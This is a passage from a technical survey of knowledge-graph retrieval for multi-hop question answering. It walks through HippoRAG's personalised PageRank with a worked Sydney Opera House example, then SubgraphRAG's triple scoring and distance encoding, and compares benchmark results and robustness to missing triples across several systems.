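Part of this improvement comes from the refining model's parametric knowledge. The model can write names that are not in the subgraph, and the system passes them to the reader as isolated nodes. Without these names, the selection would include 64.19% of the correct answers. Training a model to put correct answers first is also close to training it to answer the question. A name in the reader's context may therefore be the refining model's guess, with no triple to support it.

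A model that can only choose from the draft can't restore an answer that the first step missed. Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *SeedER* but replace the Steiner tree with a filtered expansion. At each hop, their system scores neighbours by averaging the question's similarity to the current node, the relation and the neighbour, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A trained graph network then uses the question to select about twenty of the few hundred remaining nodes.

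They also prove that similarity search has a limit that better embeddings can't remove. If a system scores each node only by comparing one fixed vector for the node with one for the question, then for some graphs and multi-hop questions the information stored per node must grow at least in proportion to the number of nodes. A network that takes the question as input before passing messages along the edges avoids this limit, if the path to the answer is still in the subgraph.

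Most of these refiners learn from known answers or from labels marking the correct nodes, and a new graph may have neither. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a training objective that needs no such labels and favours the smallest subgraph with enough information to answer the question.

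## How HippoRAG ranks passages by a random walk from the query entities

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) scores every node in the graph by how easily a random walk from the query entities reaches it, whereas G-Retriever either selects a node or leaves it out. The method was designed for collections of documents and uses the node scores to rank passages. The reader model therefore receives ordinary text, and HippoRAG uses the graph only to find it. The name comes from a theory that the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored elsewhere in the brain.

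### From passages to a graph

A language model (GPT-3.5 in the original experiments) lists the named entities in each passage and then writes triples about them. It has no fixed list of relations, and the same entity can enter the graph under several names. HippoRAG therefore compares the embeddings of the nodes and adds an edge between any two whose similarity exceeds 0.8. These synonym edges let a search continue from one spelling of a name to another. For one collection of 11,656 passages, the graph had 107,448 distinct triples and 191,636 synonym edges.

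A language model extracts the names in the question, and the system matches each name to the node with the most similar embedding. The search starts from these nodes. The rest is arithmetic, so retrieval needs one language model call, compared with up to 22 for Think-on-Graph.

### A walk that keeps restarting

The arithmetic is personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A random walk begins at a starting node. At each step it either jumps back to a starting node, with probability r, or follows a randomly chosen edge from its current node. A node's score is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run:

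p(v) = r × s(v) + (1 − r) × Σ p(u) / d(u)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, and d(u) is the number of edges at u. The term s(v) is the share of restarts that go to v, which is zero unless v is a starting node. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set r to 0.5 and let the walk follow edges in both directions.

A program can solve the equation by starting from any set of scores and applying the formula until they stop changing. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, derives the solution directly. If P is the matrix of step probabilities and I the identity matrix, then

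p = r × (I − (1 − r)P)⁻¹ × s = r × (s + (1 − r)Ps + (1 − r)²P²s + …)

Each term in the series covers walks of a single length, counted in steps since the last restart. With r at 0.5, walks of zero, one, two and three steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so nodes far from the query entities score low.

### Australia outranks Denmark

The Sydney question names one entity, the opera house, which is therefore the only starting node.

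| Node | Hops from the start | Edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 0 | 3 | 0.592 |
| Jørn Utzon | 1 | 4 | 0.118 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2 | 0.113 |
| 1973 | 1 | 1 | 0.099 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 | 0.028 |
| Copenhagen | 2 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Pritzker Prize | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Jan Utzon | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Denmark | 3 | 1 | 0.004 |

Australia scores nearly seven times as high as Denmark. The direct route to Australia takes two steps. The walk moves from the opera house to Sydney with probability 1/3 and from Sydney to Australia with probability 1/2, so this route contributes 1/8 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.021. The route to Denmark takes three steps and passes through Utzon, whose node has four edges. It contributes 1/16 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.003. The rest of each score comes from walks that double back.

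The words "architect" and "born" have no effect on these scores. The question "In which country is the Sydney Opera House?" would start from the same node and produce the same scores, but its right answer is Australia. Lowering the restart probability r makes the walk travel further, but the walk still ignores those words. As r approaches zero, each node's score approaches its share of all the edge ends in the graph, wherever the walk started. Denmark would then tie with Australia, and Utzon would rank first because his node has the most edges.

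HippoRAG ranks passages, however, so the right country can reach the reader even if its own score is low. A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the nodes extracted from it, with each node counted once per mention. Suppose the eight triples came from four passages, one each about the opera house, Utzon, Sydney and Copenhagen, and each passage mentions its nodes once. The passages then score about 0.92, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.02, in that order. The top two give the reader the facts that Utzon designed the building and was born in Copenhagen, so it must supply only the country that Copenhagen is in. The passage that places Copenhagen in Denmark ranks last, and in a large collection other passages could push it out of the top five.

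### Several starting nodes and the weight of rare ones

A second starting node helps if it is closer to the answer. If the question also named Utzon and the restarts were divided equally between the two nodes, Denmark would score 0.013, almost as high as Australia's 0.016.

Starting the walk from two nodes also raises the scores of the nodes between them. For the question "Which Pritzker Prize winner designed the Sydney Opera House?", the walk starts from both the prize and the building. Utzon, who is connected to both, scores 0.212, and Sydney scores 0.061. When the walk starts only from the opera house, Utzon and Sydney score nearly the same. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give the example of searching for a Stanford professor who works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. Many people are connected to either Stanford or Alzheimer's research, and a passage about the right person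 may not mention both. HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof first, while the two methods it was compared with left him out of their top three. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show only a few such questions, which they wrote themselves.

HippoRAG favors starting nodes that appear in fewer passages, because they narrow the search more. It multiplies each starting node's restart probability by 1/n, where n is the number of passages from which the node was extracted. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call this weight node specificity. If the opera house appears in 10 passages and the Pritzker Prize in 40, the walk restarts at the opera house four times as often. The weighting has no effect when there is only one starting node.

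### The results of 2024

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on 1,000 questions from each of three sets based on Wikipedia. They compared it with ColBERTv2, which ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. They measured recall in the top five passages instead of the top five triples.

| Question set | ColBERTv2 | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2 | 89.1 |
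| MuSiQue | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| HotpotQA | 79.3 | 77.7 |

The HippoRAG paper attributes the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA partly to its questions, which centre on named entities and so suit a search that starts from names. It argues that HotpotQA seldom requires combining information from several passages, because its irrelevant passages are easy to recognise by similarity alone. It also concedes that HippoRAG is weakened by discarding everything in the question except the names. Averaging HippoRAG's scores with ColBERTv2's for questions whose names had no close match in the graph raised recall on HotpotQA to 80.0.

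The benefit is clearest when the top five passages must include every passage a question needs. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG retrieved the full set for 75.7% of questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. One MuSiQue question, "In which district was Alhandra born?", has the same form as the Sydney question. One passage says the footballer Alhandra was born in Vila Franca de Xira, and another places that town in the Lisbon District without mentioning him. HippoRAG ranked the second passage directly after the first, while the passages ColBERTv2 ranked next were unrelated.

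Much of the gain comes from the walk. Scoring passages by the starting nodes alone gave a recall of 61.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Passing some probability to their immediate neighbours raised it to 74.7, and the full walk raised it to 89.1. Synonym edges added 3.5 points on the same dataset. The weight for rare entities made almost no difference there, but it added 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.7 on MuSiQue.

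Better retrieval led to better answers, though answers improved less than retrieval did. The score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 43.3 to 59.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 26.4 to 29.8 on MuSiQue, where the reader scored 24.1 without any passages. Retrieval for 1,000 questions cost about $0.10 with HippoRAG and $1 to $3 with IRCoT, which alternates between retrieving passages and reasoning about them. Indexing 10,000 passages for HippoRAG cost $15.

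In a sample of 100 errors on MuSiQue, 48% occurred because the names extracted from the question left out something essential. For example, the system extracted only "Windows 8" from a question about when an internet browser's version of Windows 8 became available. Errors in extracting triples from the text caused another 28%. In the remaining 24%, the walk failed even though the names and triples were right.

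### What HippoRAG 2 changed

The reliance on names proved costlier on simple questions. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, reran HippoRAG with NV-Embed-v2, a much stronger embedding model, and also used that model on its own. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, HippoRAG's recall was 44.4 and the embedding model's was 75.4. They then made three changes to the system:

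- **Passages become nodes.** An edge connects each passage to every phrase extracted from it. The walk can also restart at any passage, with a probability that depends on the passage's similarity to the question, multiplied by 0.05.
- **The question is matched to triples.** The system embeds the whole question and finds the five most similar triples. Their heads and tails become candidate starting nodes, so words such as "born" now influence where the walk starts.
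- **A language model filters the triples.** It removes those that seem irrelevant. If none remain, the system skips the walk and ranks passages by similarity.

The final ranking uses the scores of the passage nodes themselves. The table shows recall in the top five.

| Question set | NV-Embed-v2 alone | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 75.4 | 44.4 | 78.0 |
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 53.2 | 74.7 |
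| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.5 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 77.3 | 96.3 |

In 2024, the original HippoRAG narrowly beat a weaker embedding model on MuSiQue. Against the stronger model, it trailed by 16.5 points on MuSiQue and led on only one of these four datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA. HippoRAG 2 beat the stronger model on all four, but by less than three points on two of them.

Matching the question to triples improved recall the most. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues went back to matching names, average recall on the three multi-hop datasets fell from 87.1 to 74.6. It fell to 81.0 when they removed the passage nodes and to 86.4 when they removed the filter.

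On the Sydney question, triple matching could find both the architect triple and the triple for Utzon's birthplace. The walk would then start from the opera house, Utzon and Copenhagen. If it restarted at each with equal probability and the graph had no passage nodes, Denmark would score 0.058 and Australia 0.011. However, the similarity search may miss the birthplace triple for the same reason that KAPING's ranking might. If it finds only the architect triple, the walk starts from just the opera house and Utzon, and Australia still scores slightly higher than Denmark.

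The method works more easily when the question names the person. For "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", HippoRAG 2 found the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and started its random walk partly from Montebello. The passage that places Montebello in Rockland County ranked third. A passage about Horton Park in Minnesota ranked second, probably because "Horton" resembles "Hort".

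Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed at least one necessary passage. In 26 of them, none of the phrases left after filtering came from the necessary passages. In 50, the walk, which ignores the question, failed to bring all the necessary passages into the top five even though at least half of the starting phrases came from them.

### Letting the question steer the walk

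Several systems from 2026 address this weakness by changing the walk. In *Breaking the Static Graph*, Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed edge weights draw the walk towards hubs, which are nodes with very many connections, such as "United States". In a sample of 100 MuSiQue questions, the most connected 1% of nodes accounted for 45.7% of the probability among HippoRAG 2's ten top-ranked entities.

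CatRAG asks a language model to rate how useful the edges leaving up to five starting nodes are for answering the question. It multiplies an edge's weight by zero if the edge is irrelevant, by 0.2 to 0.3 if weakly related, by 2 to 3 if a useful step, and by 5 if it leads directly to the answer. It also adds the names in the question as weak starting nodes and strengthens the edges to passages that contain the selected triples.

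On the Sydney graph, the ratings can reverse the order of Australia and Denmark. Suppose the model gives "architect" a factor of 2.5, "located in" 0.25 and "opened" zero, and leaves all other edges unchanged. When the walk starts from the opera house alone, Denmark now scores 0.011 and Australia 0.007, because most of the probability flows through Utzon. Raising only the "architect" edge by the same factor would leave Australia ahead.

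CatRAG's measured gains over HippoRAG 2 are moderate. It found all the necessary passages for 34.6% of MuSiQue questions, against 30.5% for HippoRAG 2. On HoVer, a set of claims that take three or four hops to check, it did so for 42.5%, against 34.8%. The share of probability on hubs fell only from 45.7% to 42.5%. The reader also sometimes answered wrongly with complete evidence. With HippoRAG 2, it had all the necessary passages and answered correctly on 21.5% of MuSiQue questions, so it failed on about 30% of those for which it had every passage it needed.

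*Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (Glybovets and Makarov, 2026) avoids the extra model calls. Its system spreads scores outwards from the starting nodes for three steps and multiplies what each node receives by the similarity between its description and the question. Adding this factor raised the answer score from 34.3 to 41.7 on MuSiQue and from 51.4 to 55.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also sped up retrieval because the search dropped irrelevant branches early.

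HippoRAG still scored far higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 70.3. Glybovets and Makarov suggest this is because their graph has nodes only for people, organisations, places, events and works, while many answers in that dataset are dates or nationalities. Their comparison with HippoRAG is loose because they took its scores from another paper, which used a different reader and possibly different questions. The test with the factor switched on and off is better evidence that the question should influence the walk.

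### CodaRAG and the problem of comparing systems

*CodaRAG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps personalised PageRank as one of three searches. It first merges nodes that refer to the same thing, such as "Google" and "Google Inc.". HippoRAG would leave them as two nodes joined by a synonym edge, which the walk would need a step to cross. The three searches then collect neighbours that resemble the question, entities that score well in a PageRank walk whose edge weights depend on the question, and entities with a similar position in the graph. For a question about Apple's iPhone, the third search could find Samsung. Finally, a language model removes whatever seems irrelevant.

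CodaRAG was more accurate than HippoRAG 2 on medical questions that ask for facts (71.9 against 68.4) and on those that need reasoning (67.4 against 64.8), but it scored lower on summaries (73.1 against 77.7). Each score is based on only 50 questions, so the smaller differences amount to one or two answers. Removing CodaRAG's PageRank search lowered recall on factual questions from 89.5 to 86.0 but left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the other searches had already found most of what the model needed to answer.

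Some of the differences between systems come from how they phrase their answers. *RAGU* (2026) compares its system with HippoRAG 2, whose standard prompt asks for short answers. HippoRAG 2 led on every question set when the other systems wrote at length. When all of them had to answer briefly, it kept a clear lead only on MuSiQue, with 54.4 against 40.1. MuSiQue is the hardest set and depends most on following a chain of facts, so a random walk should help there.

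A system's score can depend heavily on the experimental set-up. LightRAG, which retrieves entities with their immediate neighbours, scored 1.6 on MuSiQue in the HippoRAG 2 experiments and 43.0 in those of Lau and colleagues, although both used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. The retrieval method alone can't explain a gap that large, so tests that change one component of a system are more informative than rankings of whole systems.

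All the walks described here follow a formula fixed in advance. A language model or an embedding can adjust the weights for each question, but the formula doesn't learn from examples of good retrieval. *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) makes this objection to HippoRAG and replaces the walk with a scoring function that does learn from such examples.

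## How SubgraphRAG scores each triple, and what happens when the answer is missing

*Simple Is Effective*, by Li and colleagues, presents SubgraphRAG, which learns from examples which triples to retrieve. A small neural network scores each triple near the query entities, and the K highest-scoring triples go into the prompt. The network scores all the triples at once instead of moving outwards hop by hop, so an early mistake can't prevent it from reaching triples further out. The selected triples don't have to form a path or even a connected subgraph. The language model then answers in a single call.

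### What goes into a score

The network takes in embeddings of the question, the head, the relation and the tail, along with a few numbers that describe where the head and tail lie relative to the query entities. As in G-Retriever, only the question needs a new embedding. The output is the probability that the triple is relevant. The method treats these probabilities as independent, so the probability of a whole subgraph is a product:

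p(subgraph | question) = Π p(triple) × Π (1 − p(triple))

The first product runs over the triples in the subgraph and the second over all the others. Treating triples as independent makes scoring fast and lets users choose K to suit the language model without retraining the network.

The numbers for position are called the directional distance encoding. Each query entity starts with a value of 1 and every other node with 0. In each round, every node takes the average value of the nodes whose edges point to it:

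s(e) in round l + 1 = average of s(u) in round l, over all triples (u, relation, e)

A second series of rounds does the same with the edges reversed. A node's encoding lists its values from every round of both series, and a triple's encoding joins the encodings of its head and tail.

In the Sydney graph, every edge points away from the opera house, so the second series stays at zero after the start. The first series gives these values:

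| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jørn Utzon, Sydney, 1973 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copenhagen, Pritzker Prize, Jan Utzon, Australia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The triple for Utzon's birthplace therefore starts one hop from the query entity and ends two hops from it. So do the triples for his award, his child and Sydney's country, so the network can tell these four apart only by their text. It can also learn rules that combine text and position. For example, if a question contains "born", a "place of birth" triple that starts one hop from the query entity may be worth keeping, whoever the person is. KAPING's ranking did not use position, so it could not apply such a rule.

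The encoding also helps distinguish Utzon from the people born in Sydney, whose triples resemble the question more closely than his does. Their edges point towards Sydney, so no path from the opera house that follows edges in only one direction reaches them. Their values are zero in both series, unlike Utzon's. The distinction is less clear in Freebase because it stores many relations in both directions.

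With two query entities, the encoding can identify a node that lies between them. For the question "Which Pritzker Prize winner designed the Sydney Opera House?", only Utzon has a value above zero in both series after one round. He gets 1 from the opera house, which points to him, and 1/3 from the prize, which is one of three nodes he points to.

Scoring each triple separately makes the last step to Denmark harder, because the network must score (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) without the information that Utzon was born in Copenhagen. It can prefer this triple to (Sydney, country, Australia) only because of the names and distances. With K at 100, the usual setting, both triples would probably be in the prompt, and the language model would have to follow the connections. Li and colleagues intend the lightweight retriever to remove most of the irrelevant triples and the language model to do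 the finer reasoning.

### Learning from shortest paths

To train the network, Li and colleagues take the shortest paths from the query entities to the known answers. They treat triples on these paths as positive examples and all other candidates as negative. Training this way needs only questions and their answers, but the shortest path is not always the right one.

Suppose the Sydney graph also contained (Jørn Utzon, nationality, Denmark). The shortest path would then skip Copenhagen, so the training labels would mark Utzon's birthplace as irrelevant to a question about where he was born. A network trained on such labels would choose the wrong triple for anyone born outside their country of nationality.

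*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* gives a similar example for the question "Which countries border Spain". One path runs from Spain to the euro to Portugal, reaching a correct answer through a shared currency rather than a shared border. Shortest paths can also leave out necessary evidence. To count the spirits associated with tequila, the reader needs all the relevant edges around one node, and no path leads to the number.

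*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) measures how much this shortcut hurts retrieval on questions with known correct paths. Training three retrievers, including SubgraphRAG, on the correct paths instead of the shortest ones raised their recall of the needed triples by 5% to 27%. The effect on precision varied, and stronger reader models benefited more from the better-trained retrievers.

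### How the retrievers compare

Li and colleagues compared SubgraphRAG with plain similarity search, G-Retriever and two other trained retrievers, RoG and GNN-RAG. RoG, from *Reasoning on Graphs* by Luo and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model to write sequences of relations, such as "architect, place of birth, country", and then follows them through the graph. On the Sydney graph, that sequence would retrieve only the answer path, but RoG would retrieve nothing from a sequence that included a relation missing from the graph.

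GNN-RAG, by Mavromatis and Karypis, scores nodes instead of triples. A graph neural network estimates how likely each node is to be the answer, and the system retrieves the shortest paths from the query entities to the most likely nodes. If Denmark and Australia both scored well, the language model would get the paths to both.

The table shows the average share of shortest-path triples and of correct answers that each method retrieved.

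| Retriever | Path triples, WebQSP | Path triples, CWQ | Answers, WebQSP | Answers, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphRAG | 0.883 | 0.811 | 0.944 | 0.914 |
| Plain similarity | 0.714 | 0.488 | 0.708 | 0.582 |
| RoG | 0.713 | 0.623 | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| GNN-RAG | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.841 |
| G-Retriever | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.545 | 0.375 |

These figures partly reflect the size of the subgraphs, since a larger selection can only raise recall. SubgraphRAG and plain similarity each returned 100 triples, about 2.3% of the candidates, so size does not affect the comparison between them. The other methods return whatever their paths or trees contain. Li and colleagues therefore varied K on both question sets, and SubgraphRAG stayed ahead even when it returned as few triples as the other methods did on average.

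SubgraphRAG was trained to find the same path triples used to measure its recall. Li and colleagues also measured recall against triples that GPT-4o judged relevant, up to 20 for each question. On this second measure, SubgraphRAG's recall on WebQSP hardly changed, at 0.865, but RoG's fell from 0.713 to 0.388. RoG was also trained on shortest paths, so the training signal alone doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to the fact that RoG retrieves only paths, which excludes relevant triples outside those paths.

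SubgraphRAG gains most on questions with several hops. For two-hop questions in WebQSP, plain similarity found 40.5% of the path triples, the trained network without its distance encoding found 68.7%, and the full system found 74.8%, so training added more than the distance encoding did. On CWQ questions with three or more hops, the distance encoding raised path-triple recall from 53.4% to 62.6% but lowered answer recall from 79.3% to 74.1%. Li and colleagues also tried adding personalised PageRank scores, the basis of HippoRAG, and saw no reliable improvement.

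Better recall usually led to better answers. When Llama 3.1 8B read the triples from each retriever with the same prompt, its F1 score on WebQSP was 70.6 with SubgraphRAG, 62.3 with GNN-RAG, 58.4 with plain similarity, 57.7 with RoG and 48.9 with G-Retriever. F1 combines the share of correct answers that the model gives with the share of its answers that are correct. But on CWQ, SubgraphRAG led GNN-RAG by less than one point (47.2 against 46.4), although it retrieved far more of the path triples. One path to the right answer may often be enough, even if other shortest paths are missing.

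The best number of triples depends on the language model. Llama 3.1 8B got clearly worse as Li and colleagues added more triples, while GPT-4o mini gave at least one correct answer to 62.0% of CWQ questions with 100 triples and 65.0% with 500.

Trained retrievers lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar questions. SubgraphRAG's recall of path triples on CWQ fell from 0.811 to 0.622 when trained only on WebQSP, and RoG's fell from 0.623 to 0.301, well below the recall of plain similarity. Han and colleagues tested retrievers trained on WebQSP on MetaQA's film graph. RoG retrieved no correct answers, and GNN-RAG retrieved at least one for 38.3% of questions, but with a precision of 0.02%.

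The size of such losses is uncertain. When GNN-RAG was trained on CWQ and tested on WebQSP, its answer recall fell from 81.8% to 69.1% in tests by Li and colleagues, and from 85.43% to 31.68% in tests by Han and colleagues.

### A reader with useless triples

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when retrieval fails completely. They gave the reader random triples, then removed every triple that contained a correct answer. The table shows F1 for two readers.

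| Context | Llama 3.1 8B, WebQSP | Llama 3.1 8B, CWQ | GPT-4o mini, WebQSP | GPT-4o mini, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphRAG's triples | 70.6 | 47.2 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| Random triples | 37.7 | 27.3 | 47.7 | 33.1 |
| No triples | 35.9 | 25.6 | 47.5 | 33.4 |
| Random triples without answers | 21.2 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 25.7 |

With useless triples, Llama lost about 41% of its closed-book score on WebQSP, and GPT-4o mini lost about 22%. The triples therefore kept both models from giving some answers that they could give from parametric knowledge alone.

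Ordinary random triples seem harmless on average only because two effects cancel out. Some selections happened to include a correct answer, which helped, and the rest did damage.

F1 does not separate wrong answers from refusals, since both score zero. Li and colleagues also used a score that penalises wrong answers and treats refusals as neutral. On the CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, giving GPT-4o mini useless triples instead of none raised this score from 44.2 to 48.8 but lowered F1 from 35.7 to 26.3. The model gave fewer right answers but must also have given fewer wrong ones, so useless triples can make a model more cautious. They can also simply make a model less accurate, as when Llama did worse on both measures on WebQSP.

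The prompt probably contributes to this. It instructs the model to answer based on the triples and includes a worked example that does so. A model that ignores its own knowledge is partly following these instructions, and a prompt that explicitly allowed answers from memory might reduce the loss.

### Refusing, guessing and remembering

In ordinary use, a failed search returns triples that look relevant, which may be more misleading than random ones. Some questions in WebQSP and CWQ have answers that are missing from the graph, so no retriever could find them. With SubgraphRAG's triples, Llama refused to answer 19% of these questions on WebQSP and 29% on CWQ, compared with 2% and 7% of the questions whose answers were in the graph. Llama therefore refused more often when the answer was missing, but it still answered most of the questions it should have refused. RoG, whose reader is fine-tuned,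 never refused.

The two systems also made different mistakes. On the CWQ questions with no answer in the graph, 78% of the answers from SubgraphRAG's reader were wrong entities from the retrieved triples, and 11% were wrong entities from outside them. For RoG trained only on CWQ, 10% were wrong entities from the triples, and 70% were wrong entities from outside them. On the Sydney question without the Denmark triple, the first kind of mistake would be answering Australia, and the second would be naming a country that appears nowhere in the prompt.

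The pattern is similar for correct answers. On the CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, 1% of the correct answers from SubgraphRAG's reader were absent from its triples, compared with 12% for RoG. RoG's fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference. More than 60% of CWQ test questions have answers that also appear in the training set, so RoG may have learned likely answers as well as how to retrieve them.

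### Deleting triples from the graph

A more direct test is to delete known facts before the search begins. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, did this with RoG, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the triples at random. In a separate test, they deleted one triple per question, chosen from a shortest path between the query entity and an answer. Accuracy here is the average share of the reference answers that appear in the output. These are the results on WebQSP:

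| System | Full graph | 20% deleted at random | One path triple deleted | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.75% | 72.15% | 65.43% | 50.46% |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.19% | 41.61% | 38.25% | 34.63% |
| G-Retriever | 53.43% | 50.88% | 49.36% | 29.72% |

Removing a fifth of the graph lowered each system's score by less than five points, and removing 5% lowered it by little more than one point at most. Deleting a single well-chosen triple lowered scores more, because it affected every question. On CWQ, RoG's score fell by 4.5 points after that deletion, Think-on-Graph's by 4.4 and G-Retriever's by 1.8.

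If every answer had depended on the deleted triple, accuracy would have fallen to about the level without retrieval. On WebQSP, RoG lost only 43% of the accuracy that retrieval had added, Think-on-Graph 62% and G-Retriever 17%. One reason is that WebQSP questions average about ten correct answers, according to Han and colleagues, and a deletion may block the path to only one of them. Other paths may also lead to the same answer. G-Retriever's small loss may reflect poor retrieval rather than robustness. It retrieved only 29% of the path triples in tests by Li and colleagues, so many of the deleted triples would never have reached its reader.

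The totals don't show whether the models fell back on memory, because a remembered answer looks the same as one found by another path. Individual cases are more informative. For the question "which country was Justin Bieber born in?", Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple that gives his nationality as Canada. The graph still contained his birthplace, London, and a triple that places this London in Canada. All three systems failed, with RoG answering London and G-Retriever answering the province of Ontario.

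Both answers are places connected with Bieber's birth, but neither is a country. The models had probably read many times that Bieber is Canadian, so parametric knowledge should have been enough. The other path, which has the same form as the last two steps of the Sydney question, was also enough. Zhou and colleagues found similar failures for the time zone of Nigeria and the city of the University of Oregon. They conclude that the systems rely on familiar, shallow retrieval patterns. They also concede that some deleted facts can't be inferred from the rest of the graph, so a wrong answer there is not a failure of reasoning.

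Their follow-up, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025), criticises the usual question sets for the same reason. Many of the questions have answers stored directly in a triple, so a high score may show only that the system can look them up.

### Where the missing triple lies

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, tested whether the position of a missing triple matters. They gave 13 systems the same small graph of evidence for each of 1,050 questions and removed up to 30% of its edges. They removed edges closest to the answer in one condition, and edges that touch a query entity but not the answer in another.

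The Sydney graph has eight edges, and 30% of that rounds to two. The first condition would remove the edges from Utzon to Copenhagen and from Copenhagen to Denmark. The second would remove two of the opera house's three edges, possibly including "architect".

Removing edges near the answer hurt every system most, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Think-on-Graph lost 11.4 points, compared with 7.0 when the same share of edges was removed at random and 3.9 when the removed edges were near the query entity. Qwen2.5 7B, which only read the triples and answered, lost the most. Some older trained systems improved when edges near the query entity were removed, one by 24.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that those edges can act as distractors.

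The small effect near the query entity is surprising because the first step of an answer path is logically as necessary as the last, but the model may often be able to answer without it. If the "architect" triple is missing but the prompt still includes the facts that Utzon was born in Copenhagen and that Copenhagen is in Denmark, the model can reach the right answer by guessing that Utzon is the person in question or recalling that he designed the building. This is easier in a small graph selected for the question than among thousands of unrelated triples.

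*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a system that recovers missing paths by using other evidence in the graph. Its advantage over comparable methods without task-specific training grows as the graph becomes sparser. Most of its remaining errors occur because retrieval misses something, and fewer because the language model selects the wrong evidence.

### The smallest subgraph that is enough

SubgraphRAG returns a fixed number of triples, whether the question needs one or ten. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* presents GFM-Retriever, which learns how much to keep for each question. Its starting point is the information bottleneck, a trade-off between two quantities:

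loss = −I(answer; subgraph) + β × I(graph; subgraph)

Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a subgraph that is informative about the answer. The second penalises keeping more of the graph than necessary, and β sets the balance between them.

The first term is hard to use in training because the answer comes from a separate language model and gives the retriever no usable gradient. GFM-Retriever therefore replaces the answer with the question. It rewards subgraphs whose combined embedding resembles the question and penalises those with many nodes or with abrupt breaks between neighbouring nodes. The paper proves that the error from this substitution is at most the uncertainty about the question that remains once the answer is known. That uncertainty can be large, because many questions can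 share an answer such as Denmark.

Rewarding resemblance to the question also risks repeating KAPING's mistake with Copenhagen. The system reduces this risk with a graph network that starts from the query entities and passes information about the question along the edges, and with fine-tuning that also uses examples with labelled entities.

GFM-Retriever's lead was larger in retrieval than in answers. On MuSiQue, its top five passages included 59.8% of those needed, compared with 49.3% for SubgraphRAG and 56.7% for HippoRAG 2. The answer F1 scores were much closer, at 41.5, 39.2 and 40.5 respectively. The paper's scores for the reader without retrieval are identical to the retrieval scores of an older keyword search, apparently because of a copying error, so they can't serve as a closed-book baseline.

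Shirzad and colleagues set a stricter limit in SeedER, which selects at most 20 candidate answers from an expansion of at most 500 nodes. On a biomedical question set, with its strongest embedding model, the expansion kept 88.4% of the correct answers and the final selection contained 79.4%. More than half of the loss therefore happened before the trained network made any choice. Expanding to as many as 1,600 nodes raised the final figure to 81.2%. With a smaller embedding model, SeedER's recall was 64.9%, compared with 26.2% for SubgraphRAG.

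But SeedER's selection is sufficient only in that it contains the answers. It returns candidate answers instead of the triples that support them. For the Sydney question, it could return Denmark without Utzon or Copenhagen, and a reader that saw only this output could not check the answer against the graph.

A very small subgraph also leaves the language model with little other evidence if one triple is missing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, removing edges near the answer lowered the scores of language models that read the triples directly by 26.7 points when the evidence graph was small and 7.4 points when it was large. The questions in the two groups differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. But a larger graph is more likely to contain a second path to the answer, and a retriever trained to remove everything redundant would remove that path too.

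## How Microsoft GraphRAG builds a neighbourhood from text

SubgraphRAG gives the reader only triples from an existing graph, whereas Microsoft's GraphRAG builds its own graph from documents and can also include descriptions, summaries and passages of the original text in its prompts. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. No single passage answers such a question, so retrieving the few most similar ones doesn't help much. GraphRAG also has a mode for questions about particular entities, which is closer to the other retrievers' search around a query entity.

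### From passages to communities

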